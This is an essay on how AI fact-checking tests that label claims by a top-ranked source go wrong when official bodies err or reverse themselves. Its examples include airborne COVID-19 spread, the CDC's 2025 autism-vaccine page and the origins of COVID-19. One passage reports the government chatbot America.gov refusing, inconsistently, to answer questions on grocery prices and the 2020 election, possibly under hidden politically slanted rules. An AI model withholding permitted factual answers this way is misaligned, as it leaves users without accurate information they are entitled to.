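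Publication bias is the obvious explanation, since journals prefer studies that find an effect and a meta-analysis can pool only the studies its authors can find. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) doubt that it is the whole explanation. They removed every significant result in the expected direction from 13 of the meta-analyses, as if bias alone had produced them all. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in 62% of cases the remaining effect was still larger than in the replication.

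They suggest that some replications were poorly suited to their participants. In one British experiment, for example, non-Muslim students imagined meeting a Muslim, which made them more willing to do so in real life. Nearly all the laboratories that repeated it kept Muslims as the outgroup, although the laboratories were spread over nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varied.

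Lewis and colleagues also found that the meta-analyses and replications largely agreed about which effects were bigger, with a correlation of 0.72. A meta-analysis may therefore be a fair guide to whether an effect exists but a bad guide to its size. A grader would need to know whether a claim is about an effect's existence or its size.

Pooled results can be much less reliable when some of the trials are untrustworthy, as happened with ivermectin, a drug against parasites. In 2021, Andrew Bryant and colleagues pooled 15 trials and reported that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19 by 62%. One of the largest was an Egyptian trial available only as a preprint. That July, a medical student named Jack Lawrence found that some of its patients had apparently died before the trial began and that many patient records looked like copies of one another. The website hosting the preprint withdrew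 it.

One fabricated trial can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose that genuine trials with 500 patients in each group recorded 20 deaths with the drug and 20 without it. A fabricated trial with 200 patients in each group then reports 2 deaths with the drug and 24 without. Pooling the results gives 22 deaths against 44, so the drug seems to halve the death rate.

Another team, led by Andrew Hill, had also reported a large benefit from ivermectin, but the benefit to survival disappeared when the team left out the studies that looked fraudulent or badly biased. In a later trial of 1,358 patients in Brazil, 14.7% of those given ivermectin went to hospital or needed prolonged emergency care, compared with 16.3% of those given a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

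A grader could not have detected this from the ranking alone. A Cochrane review published in July 2021 found the evidence too weak to say whether ivermectin worked, so meta-analyses at the same level of the hierarchy disagreed. To choose between them, the grader would have had to look at the trials they included. Lawrence and colleagues later argued that anyone pooling trials should request individual patient records, because a published summary can hide signs of fraud.

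### Smoking

Scientists accepted that smoking causes lung cancer without any trial that randomly assigned people to smoke. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared men in British hospitals who had lung cancer with similar men who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 lung cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 other patients. This was a case–control study, which is on the third level of the hierarchy. Doll and Hill then followed tens of thousands of British doctors and found that lung cancer deaths rose with the amount the doctors smoked.

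The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 with a calculation. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by $r$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have the gene, smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is

$$\frac{1+(r-1)p_1}{1+(r-1)p_0} \le \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

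No matter how dangerous the gene was, it could explain a ninefold difference in cancer risk only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and nobody had found a gene like that. The size of the effect gave much of the protection against confounding that randomisation normally provides. Doll later made this point with Peto about tenfold and twofold differences.

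A fixed ranking can handle this case when there is no evidence at the higher levels. Under the top-source rule, a grader then uses the observational studies and labels the claim true. The ranking can mislead when a weak trial appears. British researchers randomly chose some of about 1,400 male smokers and advised them to quit. After 20 years, lung cancer was only slightly less common among the advised men, and there were too few cases to rule out chance. Many of the advised men had kept smoking, and many of the others had quit. A grader who let any trial outrank any observational study might have changed the label from "true" to "uncertain" because of this result.

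### Turning the order upside down for harms

The ranking of evidence is most doubtful on whether a treatment causes harm. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In late 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride separately warned that it was causing severe birth defects. McBride presented his evidence in a short letter to a medical journal. He wrote that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5% normally. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany that November, after it had injured thousands of children.

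Waiting for a trial before acting on such reports would have been indefensible. Trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 5,000, the chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will include even one injury is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.18$$

Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 200 injuries for doctors to notice.

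The philosopher Barbara Osimani (2014), in *Hunting Side Effects and Explaining Them*, asked whether to reverse evidence hierarchies when assessing harms. Harms are often unexpected, so a trial may not record them, but a doctor who sees something strange can report it. Overlooking a harm can also be worse than raising a false alarm, because it may kill people, while a false alarm may only send them to another drug. Osimani discusses a dispute over whether paracetamol causes asthma, in which trials are scarce and other kinds of evidence have to count for more.

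This is a good reason to take weak evidence of harm seriously, but not to put case reports at the top of a new fixed ranking. McBride later blamed another morning-sickness drug, Debendox, for birth defects. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 after a wave of lawsuits, but large studies found no increase in defects. Withdrawing a drug on suspicion may still be sensible, but a test label has to state whether the suspicion is correct, and a grader would need the larger studies to decide that.

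### Do better ratings predict which results will last?

A careful rating of the whole body of evidence might do better than a ranking by study design alone. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this for a version of the GRADE rating system. They took 50 sets of trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated as high-quality evidence and prepared 160 files containing only the earlier trials from each set. Professional reviewers graded the files without knowing the final results. Gartlehner and colleagues then checked whether the early estimates had lasted.

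Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of the estimates graded "high" to last, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition. They had expected no more than 33% of the estimates with the lowest grade to last, but 54% did even on the strictest definition. When one of two estimates lasted and the other didn't, picking the one with the higher grade would have identified the lasting one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a random pick.

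The test made GRADE look worse by including only questions on which the evidence eventually became strong, which left out those where weak early findings led nowhere. The final total included the early trials, which made every estimate look more stable. Since all the studies were trials, the result has no bearing on whether trials are better than observational studies.

In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared 207 Cochrane reviews with their later updates, regardless of the rating the evidence ended up with. Ratings of "low" or "very low" had about twice the odds of changing category as ratings of "moderate" or "high". But the size of the estimated effect did not shift systematically when the rating went up or down, and the direction of the effect changed in only six reviews. The updated reviews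 contained only about a third more trials than the originals, which makes these results weaker evidence of stability.

Rank still helps a grader who knows nothing else about two studies. But the number of patients, the outcome the researchers measured and the state of the underlying data can each matter more, and a grader following the top-source rule ignores them after finding the highest-ranked study. About a quarter of the estimates that Gartlehner's reviewers graded "high" did not last, so even those estimates fall well short of the accuracy a top source needs to outweigh three fairly good independent sources.

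## What happens when an official body at the top is wrong or changes its verdict?

Official bodies also change their verdicts. A health agency may do so because new studies have come out, or because whoever runs it wanted a different answer. The second case is the kind of capture that Evans and colleagues warned about in *Truthful AI*. The top-source rule treats both cases alike because it uses only the agency's current verdict, not the reasons for it.

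The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is an obvious candidate for the top of a ranking on health claims, but its positions have changed recently. During the pandemic, it and the World Health Organization (WHO) slowly came to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. In November 2025, the CDC disowned its statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

### How officials came to accept airborne spread

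On 28 March 2020, the WHO posted a tweet that began "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". The WHO held that people caught the virus mainly from contaminated surfaces and from droplets, which fall to the ground within about a metre of the person who coughed them out. An airborne virus also travels in particles small enough to float, so it can build up in a stuffy room and infect someone on the far side. Opening a window helps prevent that, but keeping a metre apart does little.

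The WHO gave its reasons in a scientific brief the next day. One was that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. But contact tracers mostly ask patients whom they were close to, so they would have found little airborne spread even if it had been common. The WHO had announced that the claim of airborne spread was false, when the evidence supported calling it uncertain.

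On 10 April, the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao responded with an article urging authorities to accept that the virus spreads through the air. In May, the CDC's own journal published a report on a choir in Washington State that had rehearsed for two and a half hours in March. One singer had symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 people there fell ill, which is hard to explain by droplets alone. On 6 July, Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal with the support of 239 scientists, and the WHO revised its position three days later.

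The table shows how a grader who ranked the WHO first would have labelled the claim "COVID-19 can spread through the air across a room".

| From | The WHO's position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne | False |
| 9 July 2020 | Nobody can rule out spread through floating particles in crowded, badly ventilated rooms | Uncertain |
| 30 April 2021 | The virus spreads in such rooms because the particles stay in the air or travel more than a metre | True |

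A model that answered "yes" throughout would have been marked wrong for 398 days, 103 while the label was "false" and 295 while it was "uncertain". A grader who insisted on the word "airborne" would have waited almost eight months longer to accept that answer, until the WHO added the word to its public guidance in December 2021.

The WHO doesn't deserve the blame for all 398 days, because the case for airborne spread was much weaker in March 2020 than a year later. A model that said "yes" with complete confidence in March 2020 would have been partly lucky. But a well-calibrated model that said "quite possibly" would have been marked wrong too.

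Ranking the CDC first would have produced stranger results. On Friday 18 September 2020, the agency posted guidance that included floating particles in the main way the virus spreads. It removed the text on Monday, saying that someone had posted a draft by mistake. On 5 October, it accepted that the virus sometimes spreads through the air, and in May 2021 it made inhaled particles central to its account. A test builder who collected labels over that September weekend would have marked the claim of airborne spread "true", while one who started on Tuesday would not.

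Ammari (2025), in *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, studied 275,124 tweets to, from or about the CDC between January 2020 and January 2022. He describes the two agencies' reluctance to accept early findings on airborne spread as a major point of contention. Members of the public also kept old CDC statements as "receipts" and cited them against later ones. One of these receipts concerned masks, which the CDC advised against early in the pandemic and endorsed in April 2020.

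The reversal on masks is hard to classify as either kind of change. Officials had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but their earlier advice had also been meant to save masks for hospitals during a shortage. "People should wear masks" is advice, so it can become right or wrong when supplies change, even if nobody learns anything new about masks.

The agencies eventually followed the evidence on airborne spread. They probably would not have changed their verdicts if outbreaks had consistently fitted the droplet theory. In Nozick's terms, they tracked the truth, but with a long delay. During that delay, the top-source rule rewarded models for repeating the agencies' mistake.

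### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The other change took one evening. In the version of its *Autism and Vaccines* web page dated December 2024, the CDC said that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and that nobody had found a link with any vaccine ingredient either. The agency revised the page late on 19 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025). It now described the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers had yet to rule out a link with the vaccines given to infants. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

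The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had long promoted the idea that vaccines cause autism, had promised during his confirmation not to remove such statements. He made that promise to the chair, Senator Bill Cassidy.

In July 2026, Cassidy said he would support the nominee for CDC director after further changes to the page. But Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the page still described the claim as not evidence-based. By September 2026, the CDC had replaced the footnote about the agreement with one saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but the key points from November 2025 remained.

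The Department of Health and Human Services, which Kennedy runs, justified the change with the Data Quality Act, a law that requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. A spokesman said the page now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The CDC's best argument is that "vaccines do not cause autism" went further than expert reviews of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Those reviews, in 2012, 2014 and 2021, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between that vaccine and autism.

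But a lack of studies on one vaccine is no evidence that it causes autism. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the original subject of the controversy, the page acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism. It then dismisses the underlying studies because they were flawed and because observational research can't prove causation. By that standard, scientists could not have accepted that smoking causes lung cancer.

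Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that more than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people, had found no link between vaccines and autism. In NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism*, the paediatrician Paul Offit added that nobody can prove that chicken nuggets don't cause autism either.

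Offit's point is that no study can rule out every possible effect. Suppose a huge study finds that vaccinated children develop autism 0.97 times as often as unvaccinated ones, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.02. The data are compatible with an increase of 1% but not with one of 10%. A larger study would narrow the range but not reduce it to a single point. An agency that waited for researchers to rule out every effect could therefore never call anything harmless.

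Larson (2025), a toxicologist's formal request for a correction, examines the evidence on the page claim by claim. The statement that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines comes from a survey answered by 77 parents, 42 of whom blamed vaccines. The threefold risk that the page mentions for early hepatitis B vaccination comes from a study with 33 autistic children, only nine of whom were vaccinated. Not every objection is sound. For example, Larson wrongly denies that "mitochondrial disorders" is a medical term.

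The page also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no increased risk of developmental disorders. The CDC picks out a supplementary result, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Studies with many subgroups and outcomes usually produce some results like this. Even if aluminium had no effect and each comparison had only a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time.

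No discovery seems to have prompted the revision. Koda reports that the CDC made it at Kennedy's direction (*What parents should know about autism and vaccines*), and Fierce Pharma headlined its report *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*. Debra Houry, a former chief medical officer of the CDC, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists had no part in the revision (*After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*). Demetre Daskalakis, another former official, told NPR the same. Both had resigned that August and were critics of Kennedy, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But nine months after the revision, Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour (2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*).

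### One answer on two days

Suppose a test includes the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" and takes its label from the CDC. Here are the marks two fixed answers would get the day before the revision and the day after.

| Model's answer | 18 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "No, vaccines do not cause autism." | Right | Wrong |
| "Nobody knows whether vaccines cause autism." | Wrong | Right |

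If ten of a test's 200 questions depended on this page, a model that scored 90% on Tuesday could score 85% on Thursday. Its developer might waste weeks looking for a fault in the model.

The marks also depend on which part of the page the grader relies on. The table assumes that she uses the key points and labels "vaccines do not cause autism" uncertain. A second grader, or a program that extracts headings, could rely on the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism*" and keep the label "true". Two graders with the same ranking would then disagree about the same page on the same day, although agreement between graders is one of the main reasons for using the rule.

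The old verdict passes Nozick's test reasonably well. It rested on reviews of large studies, which would probably have found a substantial effect if one existed. The CDC had also shown that it would act on evidence of harm. In 1999, it stopped recommending a new rotavirus vaccine within about a year of its launch, after doctors reported that some infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction.

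The new verdict fails the test, because Kennedy would presumably have wanted the same text whether or not vaccines cause autism. Suppose that an agency following the evidence would withdraw a "no link" statement 5% of the time if there was no link and 95% of the time if there was one. A withdrawal by such an agency would be alarming. But if the agency's head would order it in either case, it carries no information. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the evidence had driven the change should compare these probabilities:

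$$P(\text{withdrawal} \mid \text{no link}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

$$P(\text{withdrawal} \mid \text{link}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.995$$

An official body is only slightly more likely to withdraw the claim that vaccines do not cause autism if there is a link than if there isn't. If a reader was 98% confident in the claim on 18 November, she should still have been 97.8% confident on 20 November, after the withdrawal. The top-source rule would have changed the claim's label completely.

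Defenders of the rule can reply that the discretion graders needed to keep the label correct in 2025 would have been dangerous earlier. In 2019, a grader who shared Kennedy's views could have declared the CDC captured by drug companies and overruled it. This is a serious objection to letting graders override a source on instinct. It is weaker if graders have to name the evidence that justifies the override, because critics could have checked the 2019 grader's evidence against the large studies and found it inadequate. But a test with that requirement no longer relies only on a fixed ranking, because someone has to examine the evidence for the claim.

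### Official records against official statements

A government's records can conflict with its statements. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. It promises "simple answers only from official government sources" (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*), and on its first day its answers from those sources contradicted the president.

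In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) compared the chatbot's answers with President Trump's recent claims. Trump had said that grocery prices had come way down since Joe Biden left office, but the chatbot cited Bureau of Labor Statistics data showing that they had not. Trump had also said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot gave a figure of 139 farm bankruptcies for 2023. That figure covers only one type of bankruptcy in one year, but the gap is far too large for those limits to explain.

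It also contradicted Trump on the 2020 election. When asked about widespread fraud, it said official federal assessments had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

This is good evidence for relying on official records. Statisticians collect prices every month using a method they chose in advance, and they would have reported a fall if prices had fallen. Election officials certify results under fixed procedures, whoever wins. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, yet a year later the bureau's figures still contradicted him. A grader who ranked such records above politicians' statements would have labelled these claims correctly.

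The chatbot was less dependable. Legum found that by Tuesday afternoon it was refusing to answer the question about grocery prices, though it answered similar ones that evening. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that she asked about the election on Wednesday morning and the chatbot refused to provide "political commentary, including election results". When a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question, it answered that Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article came out that afternoon, the chatbot was answering her too.

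The evidence doesn't settle whether the administration was to blame for the refusals, as Legum said. David Nesting, a former government technology official, told Lotz that the question might be close to the model's limit for political topics, so that chance decided whether it answered each time. Gemini and Grok might also treat the question differently, and the site may store some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance was a possible explanation, but also thought the site's hidden rules might favour the president's views. On the day of the refusals, the chatbot still used official price data to reject his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

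If a test used America.gov as its top source, the site's refusal to give a verdict would do less harm than a changed verdict, because the next source could still label "Biden won the 2020 election" true. A refusal would do more harm if the grader recorded it as "uncertain" instead of checking the next source.

Health questions are harder for such a chatbot because many have no record like a price index to settle them. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. She notes that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the CDC. An answer that accurately repeats the CDC's page on autism is misleading, even though the source is official.

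On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. But a chatbot that draws only on his own department's publications can't offer an independent view of that department's positions.

Even so, a source can be poor on one vaccine question and good on another. When Legum asked the chatbot about Trump's statement that the United States required "72 jabs" for children, it used CDC material to explain correctly that the agency issues guidance and that combined vaccines reduce the number of injections. A grader who stopped trusting the CDC altogether after November 2025 would lose useful evidence about what the agency recommends.

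Ranking records above statements therefore works best when a claim is about something that officials count. It would not have settled the dispute over airborne spread, where the record of 75,465 Chinese cases helped to mislead the WHO. Political interference can also make records unreliable. In 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and for years afterwards private estimates of inflation were often more than twice the official figure. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013 for failing to correct its data. A test that ranked Argentina's statistics office above private economists would have marked the better estimates wrong.

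### Freezing the page or asking more agencies

A test builder could also keep her labels stable by using a dated copy of each source. A copy of the old CDC page printed on 7 August 2025 survives, and a test that used it would have kept the label "true" that November. Every developer would be scored against the same copy, so a score could not fall just because a website had changed.

But freezing a page also preserves its mistakes. A builder who froze the WHO's guidance on 1 April 2020 would still mark "COVID-19 can spread through the air" false today. She also has to choose the date. If she picks 2024 because she distrusts Kennedy, she has judged the source's reliability herself, and a builder who trusts him could pick 2026 for the same kind of reason.

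A neutral rule, such as always using the version from two years earlier, doesn't solve this. Under that rule, tests would have treated the WHO's denial as correct from March to July 2022, long after the WHO had abandoned it. They would start using the CDC's revised page on autism in November 2027, unless the CDC had corrected it by then and the test's builder made an exception. The delay gives people time to notice that an official body has been captured, but someone still has to act on it.

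Panels of agencies from several countries deal with capture better. The WHO has reviewed research published up to 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link between vaccines and autism. Britain's National Health Service likewise tells parents that there is no evidence linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. One government can change its own agency's website overnight, but it can't easily change those of its neighbours. If five agencies are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 99.1% of the time. If one becomes captured and always gives the wrong verdict, at least three of the other four must be right:

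$$0.9^4 + 4 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.6561 + 0.2916 \approx 0.948$$

The panel would still be right on about 95% of claims, while a test that ranked the captured agency first would be wrong on all of them.

The builder has to choose the voting rule carefully. If she requires unanimity and marks a claim "uncertain" otherwise, the CDC's revision alone changes the label on autism, and any government that controls one agency can veto any "true" or "false" label in the test. A majority rule removes that veto.

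Following the majority of agencies would have done little to correct the verdict on airborne spread, because most of the agencies made the same mistake. The WHO and the CDC both emphasised droplets in the spring of 2020, and many national agencies followed the WHO. Japan was a partial exception. From March 2020, its experts warned the public about closed spaces as well as crowds and close contact. On a typical panel, the other agencies would have outvoted Japan, and a grader who saw only the majority's verdict would have missed Japan's warning, which was the best clue that the verdict was wrong.

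A builder could combine these defences by freezing her labels and updating them only when agencies in several countries had changed their verdicts and cited new evidence. That would have left the label on autism unchanged and, by mid-2021, corrected the one on airborne spread. The airborne label would still have been wrong for the year or so before the agencies changed their verdicts. This approach also assumes that agencies eventually agree, and they have not agreed on the origin of COVID-19.

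## How does a rigid tie-break behave on contested claims?

Official bodies have disagreed for years about where COVID-19 came from. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. An infected animal may have passed the virus to people, perhaps at the city's Huanan market, where traders sold live wild animals. Or the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. Most suspicion has fallen on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose scientists studied bat coronaviruses. A test that follows the top-source rule has to give the claim "COVID-19 came from a laboratory" a single label despite this dispute.

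### What the sources have concluded

In March 2021, a joint team from the WHO and China ranked a laboratory accident last of four explanations for the origin of COVID-19 and called it "extremely unlikely". According to CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thought the team hadn't examined that explanation thoroughly enough. The United States and 13 other governments complained that the team had lacked access to complete, original data.

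The WHO then appointed an advisory group of 27 scientists. They concluded in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the weight of the available evidence suggested an animal origin. They could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the health records of laboratory staff or details of safety practices. Three members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. Twenty-three of the original members repeated the group's conclusion in *COVID's origins* (February 2026), a comment in *Nature*.

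US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 since their first joint assessment in 2021. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes such assessments, favoured an animal origin with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three agencies were undecided. The Department of Energy had sided with the FBI by 2023, and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes the memo that recorded the CIA's change. The other four agencies and the Council still favoured an animal origin, and news reports at the time said new intelligence had not prompted the CIA's change.

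The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, released that memo with a letter dated 16 June 2026, after U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning newsroom, sued for it. Two days later, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treated the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact. The documents ODNI published that day were less conclusive. One, a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave the two explanations equal weight, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. Like ODNI, the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. More evidence may exist, since the dispute over withheld intelligence records was still going on in November 2026 (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

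Other governments add to the disagreement. China's government said in April 2025 that the virus had reached the country on refrigerated goods from abroad and that its part of the investigation was finished. The WHO's group found no new evidence that the virus arrived this way. In March 2025, two German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020.

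In the spring of 2021, fact-checkers and social media companies stopped treating the claim that the virus was man-made as false. In September 2020, the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a virologist who made the claim on television. It withdrew the article in May 2021, saying that the view of the experts it had consulted had become more widely disputed. Since February 2021, Facebook had been removing posts that made the claim, after consulting the WHO and others. It stopped on 26 May, the day President Biden ordered the intelligence review.

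Most published research favours an animal as the source of the first human infection with SARS-CoV-2. Kristian Andersen and colleagues wrote in the best-known paper on the question, *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), that they did not consider any laboratory-based scenario plausible. Studies in 2022 found that many early patients with no known link to the Huanan market had lived near it. Researchers later found genetic traces of susceptible animals in market stalls where swabs had tested positive for the virus. Neither finding shows that an animal infected the first person, because an infected person could also have brought the virus to the market.

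The 2020 paper expresses more certainty than specialists have. In 2024, Gary Ackerman and colleagues published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts, who on average gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%.

### Three rankings on three dates

Suppose three test builders each rank sources by authority. The first puts the WHO at the top because a pandemic is a health matter. The second puts ODNI at the top because it has access to classified evidence. The third prefers peer-reviewed research and, needing one source, chooses the 2020 paper by Andersen and colleagues. The table shows how each builder would label the claim "COVID-19 came from a laboratory".

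| Top source | 1 April 2021 | 1 July 2023 | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | False | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| ODNI | Uncertain | Uncertain | True |
| The 2020 paper | False | False | False |

The WHO's label starts as "false" because of the joint report and becomes "uncertain" because the WHO's advisory group could not assess the laboratory explanation in 2022 or 2025. ODNI said in April 2020 that the agencies were examining both explanations, published their divided views in 2023 and announced a laboratory leak in 2026. The paper remains in the journal as published.

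On 1 December 2026, the three builders would have given the claim three different labels, even if they had all read the same studies and intelligence reports. The labels would have differed only because the builders ranked their sources in different orders. The builders would also have known which label each order would produce for this claim, so choosing an order would have amounted to choosing the label.

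The labels also follow the evidence poorly over time. Between the first two dates, researchers published the strongest studies supporting a market origin, yet the WHO's label moved from "false" to "uncertain". The new label was an improvement, since the 2021 report had dismissed the laboratory explanation more firmly than its evidence allowed, but the new studies didn't cause the change. ODNI's label became "true" although its latest released memo showed the agencies were still divided.

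The first builder has the most defensible label today because the WHO's experts were willing to report that they didn't know. Ranking a source first doesn't guarantee that it will admit uncertainty.

### Firm labels from weak verdicts

A builder who ranked the CIA first would have labelled the claim "true" since January 2025, although the agency had low confidence in that view and emphasised in its memo that both explanations remained plausible. In intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or patchy, and doesn't correspond to a particular probability. But if the CIA's judgement amounted to a 60% chance of a laboratory origin, the label would have a 40% chance of being wrong by the agency's own estimate. A model that answered "yes, certainly" would still pass, and one that answered "nobody knows" would fail, although the second answer is closer to the CIA's assessment.

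The problem gets worse if the test allows only true and false. The builder then has to either round a verdict such as "probably not, but we can't exclude it" to one of those or leave the claim out. Rounding penalizes models that state the uncertainty correctly. The main test in FactCheckQA leaves out claims with mixed verdicts.

### Ties and silence

Many lists put several sources on the same level. If a builder ranks all US intelligence agencies equally, she needs a rule for when they disagree. A simple count favours an animal origin for COVID-19, by four agencies to three in January 2025. She could also give more weight to more confident agencies, but she would need to turn their descriptions of confidence into numbers.

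In 2021, there were five low-confidence verdicts for an animal, counting the Council's, and one moderate-confidence verdict for a laboratory. Suppose that "low" means a 55% chance of being right and "moderate" 75%. With the logarithmic weights used earlier for independent sources, the totals are

$$5\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 1.00 \quad\text{for an animal}, \qquad \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \quad\text{for a laboratory}$$

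The laboratory narrowly wins. If "low" means 60% instead, the five verdicts add up to about 2.03 and the animal wins easily. Neither total is reliable, because the agencies read much of the same intelligence, so their verdicts are far from independent. By 2025, two agencies had changed their confidence in some of their judgements, but the public version of the memo doesn't name them, so a builder can't update the sum.

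An organisation can also give more than one verdict. On the day the WHO's group published its report, Tedros said in WHO (2025) that all hypotheses "must remain on the table". The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, told reporters that the laboratory hypothesis was "speculative and unsupported by scientific evidence", according to Saudi Gazette. The statements are compatible, but a grader who read only Tedros's would probably choose "uncertain", and one who read only Venter's might choose "false".

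Venter also said that her group could not investigate the hypothesis, Shepparton News reported. A grader might reasonably treat this as silence instead of a finding of uncertainty, and move on to the next source. The label would then be "true" if that source is the White House and "false" if it is China's government. Because the WHO's scientists admitted what they didn't know, they would lose their influence over the label to a government that admitted no doubt. The top-source rule can therefore let a poor source decide a claim when better ones are careful enough to withhold a verdict.

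### Wording, jurisdiction and values

Small changes in a claim's wording can change its label even when the source stays the same. Here is how a builder who used the US agencies' joint assessment of June 2023 would label four claims that people often confuse.

| Claim | The agencies' position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| China developed the virus as a weapon | All rejected this | False |
| Scientists genetically engineered the virus | Almost all rejected this | False |
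| The pandemic began with a laboratory accident | Divided | Uncertain |
| A laboratory accident remains possible | No agency had ruled it out for the group as a whole | True |

PolitiFact's withdrawn article was about a man-made virus, which is close to the second claim. In 2025 the WHO's group found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, but added that biological data don't refute manipulation either. PolitiFact's verdict was therefore too confident but may well have been right. Its withdrawal doesn't support the third claim, which is a separate question.

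Even "came from a laboratory" is ambiguous. The WHO group's laboratory hypothesis included infections during field research. If a scientist caught the virus from a bat in a cave and carried it to Wuhan, that hypothesis would be correct even though the virus had never been inside a laboratory. A test builder can specify which events count, but her top-ranked source may have answered a slightly different question.

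She might try to avoid a single ranking by giving each claim to the body responsible for its subject. Health questions would go to the WHO, and questions about secret records would go to intelligence agencies. The origin of COVID-19 falls into both categories. It also concerns events in China, where the government has authority over the laboratories and markets and holds more of the relevant records than anyone else. A rule based on jurisdiction could therefore give the decision to the party with the most to lose from an unwelcome answer.

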